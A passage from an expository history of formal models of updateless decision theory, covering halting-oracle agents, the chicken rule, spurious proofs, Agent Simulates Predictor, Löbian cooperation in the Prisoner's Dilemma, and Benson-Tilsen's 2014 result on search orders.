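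This guarantee is stronger for the action A takes than for the others. S is sound and proves "A()=a → U()=u" for the action taken, so A does receive u. For any other action, the conditional is true whatever utility it names, because A does not take that action. The utility assigned to the action is just the only one for which S proves the conditional. The claim that A could not have done better is therefore a claim about S's theorems. Slepnev says that it matches our intuitions even though the universe is deterministic, because the oracle puts that determinism "just out of the formal system's reach."

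The same method can fail when applied to a different program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves leads to the outcome. It has no separate chicken rule, but its search has a similar effect. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take that action or another that PA proves leads to the best outcome. Now suppose the procedure is used to find the best action for a program that always returns Low, where High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that returning Med leads to a payoff of 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med. The program returns Low whatever PA proves about it, so it has no protection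 against such spurious proofs.

### Fair and unfair problems

A fails whenever there is an action for which S proves no utility, and it is easy to write a U that causes this. Slepnev hoped that the universes where A does not fail would roughly match the class of fair problems, those whose payoff depends on the agent only through the action it returns, but he said he had no strong argument for this.

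The two classes differ in some edge cases. Suppose U gives 10 for action 1 if some unrelated program halts, and 0 if it runs forever. This problem is fair, but if S cannot settle whether the program halts, even when it assumes A()=1, it proves no utility for action 1, and A fails. Conversely, suppose U gives 10 to any agent with exactly A's source code, whatever action it returns, and 0 to any other agent. This problem is unfair, but S easily proves a utility of 10 for each action.

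Slepnev did not think unfair problems of this second kind are a good test of a decision theory, since for any theory someone can write a universe that gives a bad payoff to agents that use it. A commenter replied that some unfair problems are less arbitrary, such as those where the payoff falls as the agent spends more time or energy deciding. For example, if an agent is looking for a way to prevent deaths, more people die the longer it takes. The 2011 model does not address such problems, and Slepnev said he would welcome any work on them.

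One reader suggested that when A finds no utility for an action, it could treat the missing utility as 0 and choose the best action as before. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal. Universes with missing utilities often come from games between players who are not identical, and he did not want to suggest that he had a good solution for those. Soares and Fallenstein add that chance also causes difficulty, because if an action leads to different outcomes with different probabilities, there may be no proof that it leads to any particular one.

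### Utilities that are real numbers

A's last step compares utilities, which is simple if they are whole numbers or fractions. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a LessWrong post from January 2012, argues that the algorithm does not work for real numbers in general, because no procedure can decide whether two real numbers are equal, even with an oracle.

That is too strong, because a halting oracle can decide equality for numbers that an ordinary program can compute to any precision. A program can compare closer and closer approximations of two such numbers and stop once the approximations show that the numbers differ, and the oracle can report whether the program stops. But U also calls the oracle, so its utilities may be numbers that no ordinary program can compute, and a halting oracle cannot decide equality for all of these.

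The post's other, more serious point is that real numbers in general, unlike fractions, have no standard written form, so S may describe a utility in a way that depends on A's choice. For example, let r be 10 if A()=1 and 0 otherwise, and suppose S proves "A()=1 → U()=r" and "A()=2 → U()=5". To know whether r is larger than 5, A must know what it will return. Requiring A to write each utility as an explicit fraction would prevent this, but then A could not handle a utility of π.

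The post proposes a repair that needs neither the oracle nor the chicken rule. A spends a fixed time t listing proofs of statements of the form "A()=a → U()≥u", where u is a fraction in standard form. It then returns the action with the largest u. If S is sound and A takes action a, the utility is at least the u proved for a. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search finds a proof that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000. A then returns an action with a proved utility of at least 1,000,000, and only taking one box can yield that much. If A found a spurious proof that taking both boxes yields more, it would take both, and S would have proved something false, which a sound S cannot do.

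The repair also works when the best action yields π and every other action yields less. Some fraction lies between π and the next best utility, and once S has proved that the best action yields at least this fraction, no other action can overtake it.

Slepnev thought the idea was mostly right, but it brings back the arbitrary limit that the oracle was supposed to remove. A commenter suggested that A should find upper and lower bounds for each action's utility and act once the ranges no longer overlap. The post's author answered with Newcomb's problem. If S quickly proved A()≠1, it could also prove that action 1 yields exactly 0. Action 2 yields exactly 1,000, so the ranges would not overlap, and A would take both boxes. The commenter replied that the chicken rule prevents this, and after more discussion the author agreed that the combination could work. It requires the utilities to differ,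 since the ranges for two equal utilities always overlap. The author still considered the version with the time limit valuable. The commenter agreed, more because it avoids the chicken rule than because it needs no oracle.

In March 2013 a commenter tried to do without both. The comment was on *A problem with "playing chicken with the universe" as an approach to UDT*, a post by the LessWrong user Karl, who had also written the January 2012 post. The proposal used a stronger oracle, one that reports the final output of a machine that may revise its output many times before settling. With it, A could examine every lower bound "A()=a → U()≥u" that PA proves and choose the action with the highest bound. If there was no highest bound, A would return an error.

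A reply used Löb's theorem to show that this agent always returns an error. Suppose PA proves that A returns an error. Then PA proves "A()≠a" for every action a, so it also proves "A()=a → U()≥u" for every a and every u. There is no highest u, so A returns an error. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if "A returns an error" is provable, then A returns an error. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A returns an error, and since PA is sound, A does. The argument doesn't depend on the values U returns. The commenter who had made the proposal accepted the argument and saw no way to fix the problem without adding the equivalent of the chicken rule.

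## 2012: when the predictor is weaker than the agent

In the 2011 model of Newcomb's problem, the prediction always matches the agent's choice because the predictor runs A itself. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version in which the predictor cannot run A and has only a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much it can compute, while the agent can run the predictor's entire program. Slepnev formalized this problem in 2011, and it became known as Agent Simulates Predictor. A UDT agent receives only $1,000 in it, and would probably do better if it could compute less.

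### Why the agent takes both boxes

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns what it predicts.
2. The prediction is now a proved fact, so it stays the same whichever action the agent considers.
3. With the prediction fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can follow steps 1 to 3, which lead to the same action whatever the prediction is. It therefore predicts that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the second box empty.

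Nobody makes a mistake here. The prediction is correct, and so is the agent's simulation of it.

Step 4 looks circular, since the predictor reasons about an agent that reacts to the predictor's own output. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, which orthonormal posted in 2015, shows in detail why it isn't. The predictor is a program B that searches for proofs in ZFC up to a length N:

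```
def B():
    for each ZFC proof of length at most N:
        if it proves "A()=1": return 1
        if it proves "A()=2": return 2
    return 2
```

The second box contains 1,000,000 if the predictor, B, returns 1, and nothing if B returns 2. The agent searches all proofs in PA, so it needs a halting oracle. It looks for a proof that some action leads to 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The agent has more computing power, but the predictor has stronger axioms, because it uses ZFC, which proves that PA is sound.

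ZFC has a short proof that B returns 1 if and only if PA proves that B returns 1. If PA proves it, it is true, because PA is sound. If it is true, PA can prove it by writing out B's computation, which is finite. The same holds for B returning 2. Using this, ZFC can work out what A does in each case:

- Suppose B returns 1. Then PA proves this, and so proves that taking both boxes leads to 1,001,000. A takes both.
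- Suppose B returns 2. Then PA proves this, and so proves that taking both boxes leads to 1,000. One box leads to 0, so A again takes both.

A spurious proof cannot change either result. If A acted on one, it would take an action that PA had proved it would not take, and ZFC proves that PA never refutes a true statement. So ZFC proves "A()=2" without first determining what B returns. The length of this proof grows roughly logarithmically in N, so for large N, B finds it within its limit and returns 2.

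The result reverses if the predictor and the agent swap methods, so that the predictor searches all proofs in PA and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N. The agent's computation is now the finite one, so ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that the prediction will match its action, and that taking one box leads to 1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box and receives the 1,000,000. This is a thousand times what the agent earned in the original setup, where it had more computing power but weaker axioms.

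### A stronger oracle does not help

Even with the chicken rule, the December 2011 agent takes both boxes. The rule prevents S from proving what A will do, but S can still prove what B will do, because B is an ordinary program that halts. S therefore proves a utility of 0 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both. Taking both is optimal by the model's definition because it has the highest provable utility. An agent with a length limit might have to act before it had worked out the prediction, but an agent with an oracle always works it out first.

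The outcome is the same when the predictor also has an oracle, provided the agent's is stronger. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, lets the predictor use a halting oracle to search all of ZFC. The agent's oracle is one level higher and can determine what follows from PA together with every true statement of the form "for all n, φ(n)", where an ordinary program can check φ(n) for each n. "ZFC has no proof of this sentence" has that form, so the agent can again derive the prediction. The predictor can again prove that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the second box empty. As before, if the two exchange methods, the agent takes one box and gets the million.

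*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a game from Soares and Fallenstein in which the better predictor also does worse. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A human who has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor writes 9, expecting UDT to foresee this. UDT foresees it and writes 1.

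### Nesov's finite diagonal step

In March 2012, Nesov proposed in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the agent could deal with the weak predictor by extending the chicken rule. He described the rule as one use of a more general trick: a program can defeat anything that claims to predict it by simulating the predictor and then doing the opposite of what it predicts. The proof about the halting problem uses this trick, but it also works against limited predictors that could really exist, if the program has enough computing power to simulate them. If the predictor makes only predictions it can prove, it will make no prediction instead of a wrong one.

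The chicken rule applies this trick to every proof in the agent's own formal system. Nesov's finite version covers only the proofs that A can find in its first M steps, so any computer can run it. If A proves in that time that it will take a particular action, it takes a different one.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a designer who knows how long the natural proofs are can choose M so that A never acts on a spurious proof. Suppose the natural proofs, of "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000", have length at most L, and A goes through proofs in order of length. A will then have found both by the time it has checked all proofs of length L. If it had also found a proof of "A()=1 → U()=0" by then, the two statements about action 1 would combine into a proof of "A()≠1" only slightly longer than 2L. If M is large enough to cover proofs of that length, the argument for the oracle agent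 applies again. With a sound S, A then finds only the natural utilities before it decides, so it takes one box. The designer must know L to choose M this way.

A commenter, endoself, objected that M is part of A's source code, so raising M might also lengthen the proofs about A and therefore increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in the example, where the natural proofs never analyse A's code. In general, the method needs an L that remains an upper bound after M is chosen.

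To apply the trick to Agent Simulates Predictor, Nesov changed the predictor slightly. It now looks only for a proof that the agent takes one box, and predicts two boxes if it finds none. If its proofs are sound, it fills the second box only when the agent will take one box. Under a new rule, the agent takes both boxes if it proves within M steps that the predictor fills the second box. But then the predictor would have falsely proved that the agent takes one box. So if both proof systems are sound, the agent cannot find such a proof.

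The hope is that the agent can still prove quickly that *if* it takes one box, the predictor fills the second. In the agent's calculations, the prediction would then depend on its action, as it does when U runs A twice. The agent might also be simple enough for the predictor to prove what it does. Nesov noted that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs the same combination. A player should be unable to prove "I cooperate" for a while, but able to prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates." He did not prove that the agent and the predictor succeed, and listed this first among his open problems.

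Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply foresee that such an agent takes both boxes. Wei Dai stated the problem more precisely. If the predictor fills the box, writing out its computation proves that the box is full, and the length of this proof is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that searches all proofs up to that length will find it. So unless the predictor leaves the box empty, the new rule cannot prevent the agent from proving that it is full.

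Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could compute, and that the agent acts as soon as it has a short proof of the conditional, before it learns whether the predictor filled the box. This answers the objection if the short proof exists and the agent can stop early. It doesn't work for an agent with a halting oracle, because the oracle covers proofs of every length. If the predictor filled the box, the agent would learn of it and take both boxes, so a sound predictor never fills the box for an oracle agent that applies the rule to all proofs.

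Wei Dai also asked how the agent could know which parts of the world are opponents whose choices it should make unpredictable. Nesov answered that he was not offering a complete algorithm, and suggested that the agent might treat all sorts of facts this way. He thought that if the agent cannot predict an event outright, but can predict it given each of its own actions, the event is a good candidate for one that the agent controls.

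### A predictor with a time limit

In the limited predictor problem, which LessWrong users discussed the same month, the predictor simulates the agent instead of searching for proofs. It runs the agent for N steps and, if the agent has not finished by then, assumes that the agent will take both boxes.

An oracle helps when the predictor is weaker than the agent. Suppose the predictor can run the 2011 agent step by step, including its oracle calls. The oracle does all the agent's hard computation and answers instantly, so the agent's running time has a provable bound. This requires the agent to learn the utilities by querying the oracle too, rather than by running a long proof search itself. If N is above that bound, S proves that the prediction will be correct, and the agent takes one box. S cannot derive the prediction as a fixed fact, because the predictor obtains it by running A, and the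 chicken rule prevents S from proving what A returns.

Without an oracle, the agent can fail for a reason that has little to do with its decision theory. Let N be a large random number, with no description much shorter than its binary digits. The predictor's source code must contain N, so it is more than log N bits long. Any proof about U must quote that code, so it is at least as long. The number of strings grows exponentially with their length, so an agent that searches through them all needs more than N steps to reach the proof, and by then the predictor has stopped trying to predict it.

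The agent can succeed if N is enormous but has a short definition. Suppose the natural proof has length L, and the agent can prove that it will finish within g(L) steps of finding it. If N is larger than g(L), the agent can also prove that the predictor will see it finish. In one version g is doubly exponential, so the agent succeeds when the predictor's code defines N with a triple exponential or something more compact. Such an agent works out how the utility depends on both its output and its running time, and then makes both turn out as planned.

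### Is the problem fair?

Neither problem is fair in the strict sense that the payoff depends on the agent only through its action. Nesov's modified predictor fills the box for a program that takes one box by a single line of code, but leaves it empty for a program that takes one box after a computation too long for the predictor to analyse. A critic gave a half-serious example of a "predictor" whose only instruction is to defect, with a code comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the other player will. A weak enough predictor does not respond to the agent at all, and nobody would blame a decision theory for failing to influence it.

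But Agent Simulates Predictor is less arbitrary than a world that pays some source codes more than others. The predictor is right about the agent, and it would fill the box for any agent that it could prove takes only one box. Defenders of the problem also suggest imagining a long series of these games in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. The agent's regular behaviour then matters, and its source code makes no difference. The critic accepted that an agent should learn to take one box against such a predictor, but not against one that analyses the agent's code and ignores its choices.

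A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a different defence of taking both boxes. PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable and perhaps should not act as though the predictor is. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves "A()=1 → U()=0" and does not prove "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000". The agent can prove a unique answer to what would happen if it took one box, but anyone who thinks the predictor would have foreseen that choice will consider the answer wrong.

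### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski replies that the agent should decide how to act before it has computed too much. His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs. If the agent has n steps in total, it first runs the inductor for a much smaller number, f(n), and uses the resulting probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for the full n steps and takes the action the policy returns.

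In Agent Simulates Predictor, f(n) must be small enough for the predictor to simulate the choice of policy. At that stage the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, and it can expect the second box to be full if its policy is to take one box. It chooses that policy, the predictor sees this and fills the box, and the agent still takes one box after learning that the box is full. The agent does exploit any slack in the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent takes one box with a probability just above that. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the probability, the agent always takes one box.

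Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". The agent must choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs but before it learns the prediction, and the theory doesn't determine when that is. A slower-growing f handles more problems, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Choosing f is much like choosing the arbitrary length limit that the halting oracle was supposed to remove. An agent with a halting oracle has no early stage of ignorance in which to choose its policy, so it would have to decide which questions not to ask the oracle.

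The method also relies on the predictor to wait and respond. When the other party is another agent that chooses its policy early, each agent has a reason to commit before working out what the other will do.

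## 2012 to 2013: two agents with oracles in one game

An agent with an oracle can always work out what a weak predictor will do, but not what a second agent of its own kind will do, because the chicken rule prevents S from proving what either agent will choose. This doesn't matter against an exact copy, because S proves that two calls to the same program return the same value. If the opponent is a different program, S has to prove some other connection between the two choices. Otherwise S might not prove any utility for an action whose payoff depends on the opponent.

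Slepnev had warned in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that an agent that reasons about another agent the way it reasons about itself "will fail miserably". In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader asked whether he still thought so, and proposed a test in which the 2011 agent A plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent B that cooperates if and only if the other player makes the same move. Slepnev took this to mean that B cooperates if S proves A()=B(). He argued that A would fail and B would defect, because S cannot prove that A won't act on the chicken rule, and so cannot prove A()=B(). The reader replied that the same inference would show that S cannot prove A()=A(), and Slepnev agreed that his inference was mistaken.

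It was also unclear what B should do when S neither proves nor refutes that the moves match. B could defect, or it could give up as A does when a utility is missing. The reader thought a version of B very similar to A would cooperate with A by symmetry. Slepnev said that this might be right but that the argument was too vague to check.

### Agents written as formulas

*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) gave more careful proofs and replaced the oracle programs with formulas of PA. A formula can define a value that no program can compute, so it can specify "C if PA proves this statement, and D otherwise" without calling an oracle.

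The world is a formula U that defines two payoffs, U₀ for player 0 and U₁ for player 1. The agent is a formula with two inputs, the code number of U and the number of the player it is choosing for. Its value for player i, here written Aᵢ, is:

```
D  if PA proves "Aᵢ = C"
C  if not, but PA proves "Aᵢ = D"
C  if neither, but for some numbers a > b PA proves
   "if Aᵢ = C then Uᵢ = a, and if Aᵢ = D then Uᵢ = b"
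D  otherwise
```

The formula refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. This lemma does for formulas what the recursion theorem does for programs.

The first two lines are the chicken rule. Since there are only two actions, a proof of "Aᵢ = C" is a proof that the agent does not choose D, so the agent checks D first. In the third line, it chooses C if PA proves that C gives a higher payoff. Unlike the 2011 agent, it never gives up, and it chooses D whenever it has no proof in favour of C.

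PA has to prove the statement in the third line for two particular numbers. Nisan asked what would happen if PA only had to prove that suitable numbers exist. The agent would then choose C in every game, unless the chicken rule took effect. One of the two conditionals always has a false "if" part, so the number in it can be anything, and PA can always prove that some a and b with a > b fit. Slepnev had raised a similar idea under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*. He wanted the agent to prove that one action leads to higher utility than another without naming either utility, but he could not find a form that worked.

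### What happens if the chicken rule takes effect

PA cannot prove that the chicken rule never takes effect, so a proof in PA about two agents must also cover the cases where it does. A lemma from the 2011 discussion makes this manageable, and Nisan's post begins with a version of it. Let PA⁺ be PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent". For an agent that checks D first and C second:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not choose D, PA is inconsistent.
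2. If PA proves that the agent does not choose C, PA⁺ is inconsistent.

Both follow from the arguments already given for the first and second actions of the 2011 agent, since PA⁺ is inconsistent exactly when PA proves its own inconsistency. (For a third action, a similar argument applies to PA with the added axiom "PA⁺ is consistent".)

Together with the reasoning about consistent but unsound systems in the 2011 model, this gives three cases:

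| | Agent that checks D first | Agent that checks C first |
|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | chooses D | chooses C |
| PA is consistent, but PA⁺ is not | chooses C | chooses D |
| PA⁺ is consistent | compares utilities | compares utilities |

If PA is inconsistent, each agent acts on its first check. If PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, each agent acts on its second check.

If PA is sound, only the third case can occur, but PA cannot rule out the other two. It can prove that in both of those cases, all agents with the same order of inspection make the same choice, regardless of the game or their payoffs.

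### Two players who cooperate

Nisan first checked the formula on a problem with one agent, where U assigns one fixed value to C and another to D. If PA⁺ is consistent, the agent chooses C exactly when C has the higher value.

The next game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player receives 1 if both cooperate (C) and 0 if both defect (D). If only one defects, the defector receives 2 and the cooperator −1. A₀ and A₁ come from the same formula, but they have different inputs and maximise different payoffs. It is therefore not obvious in PA that they return the same value, and the proof has to establish this.

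Nisan did this with Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves A₀ = A₁. Then PA also proves, for each player, that C leads to 1 and D leads to 0. If PA⁺ is consistent, both players act on this and choose C. In the other two cases, the chicken rule makes them choose the same action. So if PA proves A₀ = A₁, then A₀ = A₁. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A₀ = A₁. Both players therefore cooperate if PA⁺ is consistent.

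Slepnev commented that the result should not need Löb's theorem. He guessed that Nisan had made the definition asymmetric by accident, since swapping C and D in the 2011 agent affects only the chicken rule. Nisan agreed that the 2011 agent was more symmetric, because it can also fail to act, which is in effect a third action. But the asymmetry did not make Löb's theorem necessary, since Nisan later posted a proof that avoids the theorem without changing the definition.

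That proof starts from the case where PA⁺ is consistent and A₀ chooses C. A₀ must then have found a proof that C leads to a and D leads to b, for some a > b. Cooperating can yield only 1 or −1, and defecting only 0 or 2, so a = 1 and b = 0. PA has therefore proved that player 1 cooperates if player 0 cooperates and defects if player 0 defects, that is, A₀ = A₁. So PA also proves that C leads to 1 and D to 0 for player 1, and A₁ chooses C too. The same argument works with the players exchanged, so either both choose C or neither does. Their choices match in this case as well as in the two chicken cases, and PA can prove it. This again gives both players the proof they need to cooperate.

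Since the definition treats C and D differently, Nisan also considered the same game with the labels exchanged, so that D means cooperating. At first Nisan had only a conjecture about this version. A commenter suggested exchanging the letters throughout the earlier proof, but this fails because the agent doesn't respond to a proof that C is worse. It chooses D when there is no proof that C is better, so the argument has to show that no such proof exists.

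With the labels exchanged, C pays 0 or 2, and D pays 1 or −1. A proof that C is better could give three pairs of payoffs:

- 0 for C and −1 for D. Then PA has proved that the opponent chooses C, which the lemma excludes if PA⁺ is consistent.
- 2 for C and 1 for D. Then PA has proved that the opponent chooses D, which the lemma also excludes.
- 2 for C and −1 for D. Then PA has proved that the players always choose differently. But this would give both of them a proof in favour of C, and they would choose the same action.

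So the players match again, PA proves that they do, and the only provable payoffs are 0 for C and 1 for D. Neither player finds a reason to choose C, so both choose D, which is cooperation in this version.

### Karl's counterexample

All these proofs require the two players to check their actions in the same order. The 2011 post did not specify an order. Karl at first thought the order obviously made no difference, but in March 2013 he showed that it matters.

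Karl's example uses two versions of the 2011 agent, which gives up if it cannot prove a utility for every action. The versions differ only in their first step, where A checks whether PA proves A()≠D and A′ checks whether PA proves A′()≠C. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Karl has them play each other, with a payoff of 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

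PA has a model in which "PA is inconsistent" holds. In that model A defects and A′ cooperates, as in the first row of the table. PA cannot prove anything that is false in one of its models, so it cannot prove that A and A′ act alike. The rest of the argument assumes that PA is sound, which means that the chicken rule never actually takes effect:

1. In the model, A defects and receives 5. The only utility that PA could prove for A defecting is therefore 5.
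2. In the model, A′ cooperates and receives 0. The only utility that PA could prove for A′ cooperating is therefore 0.
3. Every payoff for defecting is higher than 0, so A′ never cooperates after comparing utilities.
4. Suppose A finds a utility for both actions. It has then found 5 for defecting, the highest payoff in the game, so it defects. Since PA is sound, A really receives 5, which requires A′ to cooperate. By step 3, A′ does not.
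5. A therefore lacks a utility for at least one action, and gives up.

A′ also gives up. The argument is the same with the agents exchanged, starting from a model of the second case in the table, where A cooperates and A′ defects. Two agents that would each cooperate with a copy of themselves therefore fail to act at all when they meet. If two of Nisan's agents differed in this way, both would defect, because neither could find the proof it needs to choose C.

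Karl also concluded more generally that PA can prove at most one utility for the first action an agent checks, namely the one it yields in models where PA is inconsistent. In such a model, every agent takes the first action on its own list. The utility an agent can find for its first action therefore depends on how its opponents order their actions. This is not a problem in a game between exact copies, because the opponent's matching action is the right one to consider.

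### Attempts at a repair

Wei Dai responded to Karl's post by proposing the stronger oracle already described, for machines that may revise their output. It would have removed the chicken rule, and with it the order of inspection, and allowed infinitely many actions. But by Löb's theorem, the resulting agent always returns an error.

Wei Dai then suggested that the agent apply the chicken rule by going through all theorems of PA and taking the first action that a theorem ruled out, instead of checking the actions one at a time. He asked whether two agents that went through the theorems in different orders would have the same problem. The reply was that it depends on the orders. The agents avoid the problem if PA can prove that, whenever there are theorems ruling out an action for each of them, the first such theorem in each agent's order names the same action. Otherwise PA has a model in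 which the two agents act differently, and Karl's argument applies again. According to the same reply, no redesign could avoid this dependence altogether, because PA always has a model in which every statement counts as provable, and PA cannot prove anything that is false in that model.

A less demanding way to compare actions doesn't help either. In a comment on Nisan's post, AlexMennen proposed that the agent choose C if, for some number a, PA proves that C yields at least a and D yields at most a, so the agent wouldn't need to know exact payoffs. But in the model where PA is inconsistent, A defects and receives 5, so a would have to be at least 5, and PA cannot prove that cooperating yields that much. A would defect, and so would A′.

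Slepnev replied to Karl that the 2011 post had claimed a result only for identical agents. He doubted that an agent should cooperate with a slightly modified version of itself when it cannot prove that this version will not exploit it. He said one could design families of agents that all cooperate with each other, but someone would have to decide how much their members may differ.

### Games that remained unsolved

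According to one comment in the 2011 discussion, the remaining games are trivial when the agents have identical algorithms and payoffs, and moderately difficult when their algorithms differ. The candidate solutions for agents without oracles, such as Löbian cooperation, worked only because they favoured one outcome in advance. In Löbian cooperation, an agent cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, as the later agent FairBot does. For players with different payoffs, the comment reports "no foothold at all".

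Nisan also listed the Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs as an open question, but the proof from Löb's theorem covers a simple version of it. The proof assumes only that each player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the payoffs can differ between the players as long as both follow Nisan's formula.

It does not help when the players need to act differently. Suppose each receives 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Two agents with the same order of inspection make the same choice in both cases where the chicken rule takes effect. PA therefore cannot prove a utility other than 0 for either action, although both players could receive 1. Game theorists often handle such games with mixed strategies, in which players randomise, but these agents look for a single certain payoff for each action.

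Nisan also asked whether player 1 can deduce what player 0 will do when player 0's payoff does not depend on player 1. The lemma rules out a direct proof. If PA⁺ is consistent, PA does not prove that player 0 chooses C, even if C obviously gives player 0 a higher payoff.

Nesov saw a possible way forward in Nisan's definition, where one formula serves both players. An agent could treat its own payoffs as an observation and choose a strategy that assigns an action to each possible observation. Players with different payoffs might then coordinate as copies of a single agent do. He was not sure whether or how this would work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his reply to Karl, Slepnev wrote that UDT is essentially a single-player theory, in which the player looks for perfect copies of its own decision in the world, and that games with several players probably needed a big new insight.

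## 2014: what happens when the agent knows its own search order

With one player, the chicken rule gave the 2011 agent the right answer in Newcomb's problem and the 5-and-10 problem, but that does not show that the agent needed the rule. Without it, an oracle agent can take $5 instead of $10, but only if it tests possible utilities in certain orders. Benson-Tilsen, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out exactly which orders cause this mistake in a paper dated 22 August 2014. MIRI released the paper on 30 October with a blog announcement, MIRI's *New report* (2014).

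### An oracle agent without the chicken rule

The agent has a finite list of actions, a₁ to aₙ. For each action it also has a list of possible utilities, in the order in which it will test them. The lists may be infinite, and different actions may have different orders. Slightly rewritten, the program is:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        for each utility u, in the order listed for a:
            if PA proves "A()=a → U()=u":
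                record the pair (a, u)
                go on to the next action
    return the a from the pair with the largest u
```

If two actions tie, A returns the one that comes later in its list of actions. The orders are part of A's source code, so PA can prove statements about them.

U checks which action A returned and looks up the payoff. Benson-Tilsen gives U a double halting oracle so that U could return a utility even if A never halted. A always halts, so this precaution doesn't affect the results.

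The results depend on two assumptions about U. The payoff must depend only on the action A returns, and for each action aᵢ, PA must prove "A()=aᵢ → U()=uᵢ", where uᵢ is the true payoff of that action. Newcomb's problem meets both conditions when U runs A twice. A game between two different oracle agents may not meet the second.

### Only two values matter for each action

Let fᵢ be the first utility that A tests for aᵢ. A records either fᵢ or uᵢ for this action, regardless of the rest of the list.

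PA proves "A()=aᵢ → U()=uᵢ", where uᵢ is the true payoff, so A's search ends at uᵢ or earlier. If it ends earlier, PA has proved two different utilities for aᵢ, so it also proves that A does not take aᵢ. PA can then prove "A()=aᵢ → U()=u" for every u, including fᵢ. A tests fᵢ first, so it records fᵢ. PA can carry out this argument too, so it proves that A records either uᵢ or fᵢ, though it may not be able to prove which.

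### The safe action

To deal with ties, write x ≻ y if x is the larger value, or if the two are equal and x belongs to the action later in the list. Benson-Tilsen compares actions in two ways:

- aₖ is *above* aᵢ if uₖ ≻ uᵢ, so that aₖ is truly the better action. Otherwise it is *below* aᵢ.
- aₖ *dominates* aᵢ if uₖ ≻ fᵢ and fₖ ≻ fᵢ. Whichever value A records for aₖ then beats the first value tested for aᵢ.

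An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it. The theorem is that exactly one action is safe, and A takes it. The proof assumes that PA is sound and uses Löb's theorem twice, each time to show that A cannot take an unsafe action.

Suppose that A takes aₖ although some action aᵢ below it dominates it.

1. If PA proves A()≠aₖ, it proves every utility for aₖ, so A records fₖ.
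2. A records either fᵢ or uᵢ for aᵢ, and both beat fₖ. So A does not take aₖ.
3. PA can follow steps 1 and 2, so it proves □[A()≠aₖ] → A()≠aₖ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()≠aₖ. This is false, so PA is unsound.

Now suppose that A takes aₖ although aₖ fails to dominate some action aᵢ above it.

1. PA is sound and A takes aₖ, so PA proves only the true payoff for aₖ, and A records uₖ.
2. A did not record uᵢ for aᵢ, because uᵢ beats uₖ and A would not have taken aₖ. It therefore recorded fᵢ, and uₖ ≻ fᵢ.
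3. Since aₖ still does not dominate aᵢ, it must be that fᵢ ≻ fₖ.
4. A recorded fᵢ because PA proves "A()=aᵢ → U()=fᵢ". PA can verify that this proof exists, and fᵢ is the first value on the list, so PA proves that A records fᵢ.
5. PA therefore proves that if □[A()≠aₖ], A records fₖ for aₖ and the better value fᵢ for aᵢ, and does not take aₖ.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA again proves the false statement A()≠aₖ.

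So the action A takes is safe, and no other action can be. An action above it is not safe, because the safe action is lower and dominates it. An action below it is not safe, because it does not dominate the safe action, which is higher.

To find the safe action, we can compare actions two at a time. The worse action wins the comparison only if it dominates the better one. Benson-Tilsen shows that these comparisons never form a cycle, so a single pass through the list, keeping the winner each time, finds the safe action. The comparisons use only the values fᵢ and uᵢ, so we can predict what the oracle agent does without an oracle.

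### Five dollars or ten

Suppose in the 5-and-10 problem A tests 1 first for taking $5 and 0 first for taking $10. Taking $5 then dominates taking $10, because both 5 and 1 are larger than 0. If PA refuted "A takes $10", A would record 0 for taking $10 and at least 1 for taking $5, so it would take $5. By Löb's theorem, PA does refute "A takes $10". A therefore records 5 for taking $5 and 0 for taking $10, and takes $5.

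Other first values give different results:

| First value tested for $5 | First value tested for $10 | A records for $5 | A records for $10 | A takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | $10 |
| 20 | 7 | 5 | 10 | $10 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 5 | 10 | $10 |

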